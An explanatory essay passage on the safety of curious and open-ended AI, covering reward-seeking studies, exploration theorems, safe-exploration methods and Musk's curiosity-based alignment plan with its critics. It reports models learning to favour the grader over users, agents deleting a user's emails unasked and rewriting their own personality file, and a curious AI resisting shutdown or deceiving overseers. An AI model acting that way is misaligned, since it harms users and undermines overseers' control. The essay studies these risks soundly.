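Results so far are mixed. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI taught versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that their grader rewarded one thing while their users or developers wanted another. Later versions followed the grader more often. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, repeated the test on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. The two models were trained very differently, so the second result limits how far the first applies but doesn't refute it.

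Applying the essay's hypothesis to models that write their own exercises is an inference, but it has some support, because the toy model's behaviour seemed much the same when its creator replaced simultaneous training with a curriculum of increasing difficulty. Self-play degrades when its problems become repetitive, so researchers reward proposers for variety. But if the inference holds, success at this might also make reward-seeking more likely.

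The risk probably depends on the verifier. Absolute Zero's puzzles differ in content but come in three formats with one grader, so for this risk they may count as very few environments. The solver also has little to gain from thinking about the grader, because Python checks the answers and the best way to match a program's output is usually to work it out. J-Zero's proposer writes tasks ranging from emails to debugging, and another language model scores the answers. A solver could get higher scores by learning which answers that model favours, and could use what it learned on almost every task.

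## Would a curious AI be safe in the real world?

An agent exploring the real world can make mistakes that nobody can undo, whereas a game character that dies gets another life. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies agents that are guaranteed to eventually perform well in any environment. It proves that, under one assumption about the environment, such an agent must keep trying everything, so it eventually either destroys itself or becomes unable to.

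### An agent that has to try everything

Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes that an agent can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. Cohen and colleagues drop this assumption and allow any environment that a computer program could simulate, including ones with traps, changing rules and no restarts.

The guarantee they study is called strong asymptotic optimality. It requires that

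V\*(h) − V(h) → 0

with probability 1 in every such environment. Here h is everything that has happened to the agent so far, V(h) is the reward it can expect from now on, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and V\*(h) is what the best possible policy would get from the same position. Past mistakes don't count. An agent at the bottom of a pit meets the standard if it does as well as anything could at the bottom of a pit.

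The assumption, called No Heaven, is that no course of action in the agent's actual environment leads to near-perfect reward forever, although the agent may get perfect reward now and then.

Suppose the agent has pressed a red button three times and gained nothing. One possible environment behaves exactly like the real one until the fourth press, then pays the maximum reward forever. If the agent never presses the button again, it can't tell the two environments apart, and it will miss the reward if there is one. That would break the guarantee, which covers every environment. The agent must therefore press a fourth time, and the same argument then applies to a fifth. The argument also covers any sequence of actions that a program could specify, in any recognisable situation that keeps recurring.

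Suppose that one of these sequences destroys the agent with probability at least ε each time the agent tries it. The chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1 percent, this upper limit is 37 percent after 100 attempts and 0.004 percent after 1,000, and it keeps falling towards zero. The agent can survive only if it stops having opportunities to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world normally has many ways to destroy itself.

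The proof applies to any event, not just the agent's destruction. An agent with this guarantee would eventually cause every kind of accident that it remained able to cause, including accidents that harmed people but not the agent.

### Exploration that fades but never stops

In earlier work, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, had designed an agent that meets this standard. The Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, or Inq, starts by giving some probability to every computable environment, with more for simpler ones, and updates these probabilities as it observes. It also plans "expeditions" of every length, choosing the actions that should teach it most about which environment it is in. At each step, it follows a given expedition of m steps with probability

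ρ = min{1/(m²(m + 1)), η · G}

where G is the information it expects to gain and η is a constant. The term 1/(m²(m + 1)) is a cap that keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1. It equals 1/2 for an expedition of one step and 1/12 for one of two steps. Below the cap, the probability of exploring is proportional to the expected information. Inq's initial uncertainty is finite, so there is only a finite amount of information to gain, and its probability of exploring falls towards zero.

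Even so, Inq tries everything infinitely often. A simpler agent illustrates how this is possible. It explores with probability 1/t at step t, so its expected number of explorations is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit, but very slowly. On average, this agent would explore about 14 times in its first million steps, and it would need about 10⁴³ steps to reach 100.

The theorem therefore gives little indication of when a disaster would happen, and "eventually" may be longer than any machine will run. It also covers only agents guaranteed to succeed in every computable environment, and no practical neural network has that guarantee. A trained robot may settle on one way of walking and never try another. It could still fall down the stairs on its first day, but the theorem doesn't measure that risk, which depends on the robot's training and surroundings.

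### Caution and its price

As a child, one of the three researchers wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, accepting that he might be missing out. Cohen and colleagues show that an agent can reasonably make the same choice if it weighs probabilities and doesn't insist on the guarantee.

In their example, an agent chooses between two actions at every step. Action A always pays 0.5. Action B pays 0 until some unknown moment and 1 from then on, but there is a 50 percent chance that it will never pay. The discount factor is 0.9. Always choosing A is worth 0.5. There is a 25 percent chance that B pays from the very start, so trying it once at the beginning is worth

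0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × (0.9 × 0.5) = 0.5875

and the agent should explore. But if it tries B at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that B will never pay rises to about 99 percent. Another try is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent should choose A from then on. If B begins to pay at step 1,000, the agent will never find out.

A mentor can also limit an agent's exploration. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee, which picks its own actions when trying to earn reward but lets a mentor pick them when exploring. The more information Mentee expects to gain, the more likely it is to hand over control. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the long run Mentee earns at least as much reward as its mentor would and almost never hands over control. The mentor doesn't have to be an expert. In a simple simulated world with a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both the mentor and agents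 with the stronger guarantee.

Mentee may never discover something valuable if its mentor would not try it. Its safety also depends on choosing a mentor who avoids the dangers of the task, such as a pilot for flying. Cohen and colleagues considered letting a person veto dangerous actions instead, which would interfere less with the agent. However, a person who would never carry out a complicated and dangerous plan might still fail to recognise the danger when an agent begins one.

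### Safe exploration in practice

Most practical methods don't promise success in every environment. They limit where an agent can explore or which actions it can try.

The simplest safeguard is to let the agent make its mistakes in a simulator, as developers of self-driving cars do. But every simulator is inaccurate in some way, so the agent may fail when it moves to the real world. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, expect many near-term failures to arise this way. They suggest training agents in a crude simulator and testing them in a more accurate one that stands in for reality. Curiosity could make the problem worse, since a curious agent looks for whatever is unusual about its environment. On Cloos and colleagues' simulated island, agents discovered a rule about throwing that the designers hadn't known was in the code. An agent that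 learned to rely on such a quirk could fail badly where the quirk was missing.

Another method allows only actions that the agent can probably reverse. For example, it might enter a room if it expects to be able to get out again, but not jump into a hole. But small risks add up. If each action had a 99.9 percent chance of being reversible, the chance that 1,000 actions were all reversible would be only about 37 percent. The estimates are also likely to be least reliable in unfamiliar situations, which a novelty reward encourages the agent to seek. Many ordinary online actions are irreversible, including sending an email or publishing a password.

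Developers can also penalise side effects, which is called impact regularisation. A simple version subtracts λD from the agent's reward, where D measures how many situations its action has made permanently unreachable and λ sets the size of the penalty. For example, a robot exploring a room might earn a novelty reward of 1 for smashing a vase. Nobody can restore the vase, so D is above zero, and a penalty of 2 would reduce the robot's total reward to −1. But if the penalty is too large, the robot will do nothing useful, and if D leaves out something people care about, such as their privacy, the robot can harm it without penalty.

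A sandbox cuts an agent off from the outside world, so its designers don't have to list every kind of harm, but this works only while the sandbox stays closed. Anthropic's October 2026 report *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* describes Claude models taking unintended actions on real websites, although no curiosity reward was involved.

Ecoffet and colleagues propose a test that shows how hard the general problem is. An algorithm would have to discover as many new behaviours as possible without ever crashing a robot into a wall. It would need to predict which untried behaviours lead to a crash, and the newer the behaviour, the less evidence it would have.

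### Can anyone steer an open-ended search?

Open-ended search is meant to keep producing new things without a fixed final goal, so it is harder to list forbidden outcomes for it than for a robot in a room. Ecoffet and his colleagues ask whether people can control such a process without destroying its creativity.

Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish between what the designer wants, what the process rewards, and what the resulting agents pursue. As an example, they suppose that evolution's purpose is to produce beneficial intelligence. Evolution rewards survival and reproduction, but the people it produced pursue food and sex, sometimes while using birth control. In ordinary machine learning, the reward is usually a direct translation of the designer's aim, whereas in open-ended search it is often a guess about which conditions might eventually produce what the designer wants. Ecoffet and colleagues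 compare the designer's position to that of someone regulating an economy.

Ecoffet and colleagues also suggest that it could be good for agents to outgrow what the process rewards. People have used reason to question their inherited drives, and they credit this with much of what is valuable in human life. Most safety research, by contrast, aims to keep an AI's goals from drifting from those its designers chose. But agents that are free to change their goals may not choose better ones, and the paper leaves open whether they would come to share human values.

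The evidence from nature is mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes within 30 generations, which shows that people can sometimes reshape the products of evolution. But cane toads released in Australia to solve one problem didn't solve it and caused ecological havoc. For artificial systems, Ecoffet and colleagues suggest running a search for a while, making several copies, and continuing each with different random choices. If the copies ended up very different, designers would have little hope of predicting the result from the starting conditions.

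### Is open-endedness necessary?

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, argue that AI can't surpass people across a wide range of tasks without this kind of search. They call a system open-ended if an observer finds its products both novel and learnable. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting product number T after seeing the first t products. The two conditions are:

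- **Novelty:** for any t and any later T, there is a still later T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- **Learnability:** ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T.

Suppose an engineering student who has studied 10 aircraft designs predicts the 11th with an error of 2 and the 20th with an error of 5. The designs are novel because the later one is harder to predict. If studying the first 19 designs reduces the error on the 20th to 3, the designs are also learnable. Television static is not novel in this sense, because once the observer knows that the screen is random, later frames are no harder to predict than earlier ones.

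Hughes and colleagues argue that a superhuman AI must make discoveries that are new to people. A model trained on a fixed dataset can't do this indefinitely, because an observer who had learned the whole dataset would eventually find nothing new in its output. The system must therefore keep gathering new evidence, much as scientists do. The existing systems in their examples are far from this. AlphaGo kept finding new strategies, but only for Go. AdA, an agent trained on a vast range of simulated 3D tasks, began to run out of novelty after about a month.

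The argument is more convincing about building a superhuman AI than about using one. A frozen copy of AlphaGo would still beat the best human players without inventing new strategies. Developers might likewise use open-ended search in a closed environment, then release a system that no longer explores. It would gradually become outdated, but people could test it before release.

Hughes and colleagues want researchers to pursue safety and open-endedness together. They point out that if people can't understand a system's discoveries, those discoveries aren't learnable for them, so by definition the system is no longer open-ended from a human point of view. This gives developers a practical reason to make discoveries understandable, but understandable discoveries can still be harmful. For example, a series of increasingly ingenious computer viruses could be both novel and learnable. Hughes and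 colleagues acknowledge such dangers and list safe exploration and limits on side effects among the possible remedies.

### Safety before deployment

In *Position* (2026, first posted in 2025), Sheth, Wehner and colleagues use almost the same definition to argue that safety must come before deployment. If a system keeps producing things that are harder to predict, passing a safety test today is weak evidence of what it will produce next year. They also argue that no open-ended system can maximise safety, speed and novelty at once, so developers should decide openly which to sacrifice. Developers could give systems more freedom in art and games than in drug discovery or robotics.

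Sheth and colleagues present examples from OpenClaw, a software agent that works on a user's behalf, as early signs of the problem. One agent began deleting a user's emails after a memory-compression step discarded an instruction to ask first. Another scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own personality file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. These cases show that an agent's safety can change after release. They are weaker evidence about open-ended search, because losing an instruction is a memory fault that could also affect an agent with a fixed task.

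The mathematical argument for unpredictability shows that if an observer stops learning at some point, some later products will be harder for that observer to predict. But under the learnability condition, an observer who keeps watching will predict better. The argument therefore supports repeated testing and approvals that expire, without showing that oversight must fail. The claim that safety, speed and novelty always conflict rests on reasoning and examples, not measurements, and may not hold everywhere. For instance, a program that checks proofs can let a system work faster while also catching its errors.

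The two papers disagree less about timing than their titles suggest. Sheth and colleagues say developers must address the risks before further development, but they also tell their critics they don't want to restrict development broadly. If developers only had to address the risks before deployment, Hughes and colleagues could accept much of this position, since they say nobody should build a powerful open-ended system with unsolved safety problems.

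### Elon Musk's case for a curious AI

Elon Musk has argued that curiosity could itself make a very powerful AI safe, rather than being a source of risk that other measures must contain. When he presented his company xAI in July 2023, he said the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking", as Shin (2023) reported in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*. He reasoned that a superintelligence would find humanity more interesting than its absence, and added that all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system together are probably less interesting than humanity.

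Musk gave a fuller version in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He doesn't expect people to keep control of AI vastly more intelligent than they are, so he thinks its values will matter more than people's ability to give it orders. He wants it to try to understand the universe, which includes finding out what becomes of humanity. He argues that eliminating people would free only enough material for a tiny increase in the number of robots, many of them identical, and would destroy information that the AI could never recover.

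This argument is stronger than the comparison with rocks because it is based on both what the AI would gain and what it would lose by sparing Earth. Earth makes up about three millionths of the solar system's mass. An AI that could already use everything else would give up very little by leaving the planet alone, so even a slight interest in people might be enough to protect them. But an AI that was just starting to expand would have only Earth to draw on, and would give up far more by sparing it.

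Musk also told Patel that these are probabilities, not certainties. In an October 2026 interview with his biographer Walter Isaacson, he again named truth-seeking and curiosity as the most important principles for safe AI, according to an edited Chinese translation in Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026). The article also summarises his view that a superintelligence would treat people much as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve. Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk says ‘people will find ways to be happy’*, which covers the same interview, reports that he joked, "I hope AI is nice to us."

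### Being interesting is not the same as being safe

In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), the blogger Scott Alexander points out that scientists' curiosity about fruit flies seldom benefits the flies. A curious AI might find human suffering as interesting as human happiness, or keep half of humanity miserable as a control group. Scientists have built colonies of healthy, contented rats to see what would happen, then gone back to other experiments once they found out.

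Alexander also doubts that an AI would need to keep people around to study them. It might scan everyone and run simulations instead, and choose crude ones if they took fewer resources. This objection depends on how much detail the AI wants. A crude simulation can't show what real people would do in situations it leaves out, so an AI that wanted to know exactly how human history would turn out might still need real people. Even then, it would have no reason to let them live as they wished.

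Patel raised a related problem, which is that people study chimpanzees and protect some of them, but don't help them spread across the world. He also doubted that a commitment to truth would bring good values with it, since scientists working for the Nazis and the Soviet Union made real discoveries. Musk replied that many of those scientists were trapped in systems they didn't necessarily believe in. That may be true of some, but it doesn't answer the objection, because their truth-seeking didn't stop them from helping those governments.

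The blogger thezvi argues in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that Musk compares humanity with too few alternatives. An AI that maximised interest would keep people only if it found them more interesting than anything else it could make from the same resources. If identical robots were dull, it could build varied ones. The post also distinguishes understanding the universe from watching interesting things happen. For an AI that wants to know what will become of humanity, extinction is the easiest answer to confirm.

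### What the curiosity formulas would reward

Musk hasn't given a formula for what counts as interesting. Researchers' formulas show whether his conclusion follows from the kinds of curiosity engineers have built, but not what every possible kind would lead to.

An AI rewarded for prediction error would get more reward from random letters than from human writing. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in the 1950s that printed English carries roughly one bit of information per letter, because a reader can often guess what comes next. A letter drawn at random from an alphabet of 26 carries log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits, so it is harder to predict than a letter of written English. This is a version of the noisy-TV problem, and Alexander anticipated it when he suggested that an AI with the wrong measure of complexity might replace people with random noise.

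A reward for information gain avoids this trap, but the reward eventually runs out. The proof that Inq's exploration fades applies to everything in its environment, including people. The theorem sets no time limit, so humanity might keep such an agent busy for a very long time, but interest that is certain to fade is a poor basis for permanent protection. Rewarding information gain can also favour experiments over observation. An agent that wanted to know how people respond to hunger could learn sooner by taking away their food than by waiting for a famine.

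An agent rewarded for learning progress stops earning reward from studying people once its forecasts of them stop improving, which can happen while people are still partly unpredictable. Musk's best reply would be that human culture keeps changing, so there will always be something new to learn. But such an agent would also have a reason to cause changes, and it might learn more from a war than from a decade of peace.

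A reward for influence would be higher when people responded predictably to the agent's actions. The agent could therefore get more reward from a population that always obeyed than from one that made its own decisions.

The definition proposed by Hughes and colleagues comes closest to Musk's idea, because it excludes noise and requires endless novelty. Human science and art might satisfy it, but a society of machines might too. Whether a system meets the definition also depends on the observer. In their example, a system designs aircraft that are new to a person studying aerospace engineering, but a superintelligent alien might understand the same designs and find nothing new in them. They conclude that humans must be the observers who matter most for safety, whereas Musk's argument relies on what the AI finds interesting.

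### Teaching the right kind of curiosity

Even a perfect definition of curiosity would not be enough to make an AI safe, because developers would still have to train the AI to follow it. Alexander imagines rewarding an AI whenever it acts curiously. The AI explores jungles, sends probes to Neptune's moons, and passes every test. But it may have learned to want to know where every atom in the solar system is, which would be easiest if the solar system were empty. Another AI might be curious only about things that already exist, and forbid people to have children because children would make the world more complicated.

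These examples are deliberately extreme, but they illustrate a real problem. Different goals can lead to the same behaviour in training and very different behaviour later. Training can also have unintended effects, such as the weakened refusals of models trained on their own puzzles. Alexander notes that every AI developer faces this problem, not just xAI.

Musk replied to Patel that reality is the best verifier, because a rocket with a design error will blow up. Physical tests can catch false beliefs about physics, but Patel pointed out that an AI could be right about physics while lying to people about what it had done. Musk also wants tools for tracing an AI's mistakes and deceptions to their origin. Such tools would help with any goal, so they don't give curiosity an advantage over other goals.

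Alexander would rather have AI that follows orders. Its owner could tell it to be curious, then tell it to stop if it began to hurt people. A maximally curious AI would have no such reason to stop. It might even have a reason to resist being switched off since, as Musk himself says, an AI has to exist to understand the universe.

Alexander thinks understanding the universe would be an admirable goal for an AI, as long as it isn't the whole safety plan. Curiosity has a limited role of this kind in Cohen and colleagues' Mentee agent. Expecting to learn something makes the agent more likely to ask its mentor for help, and the mentor then decides what to do.
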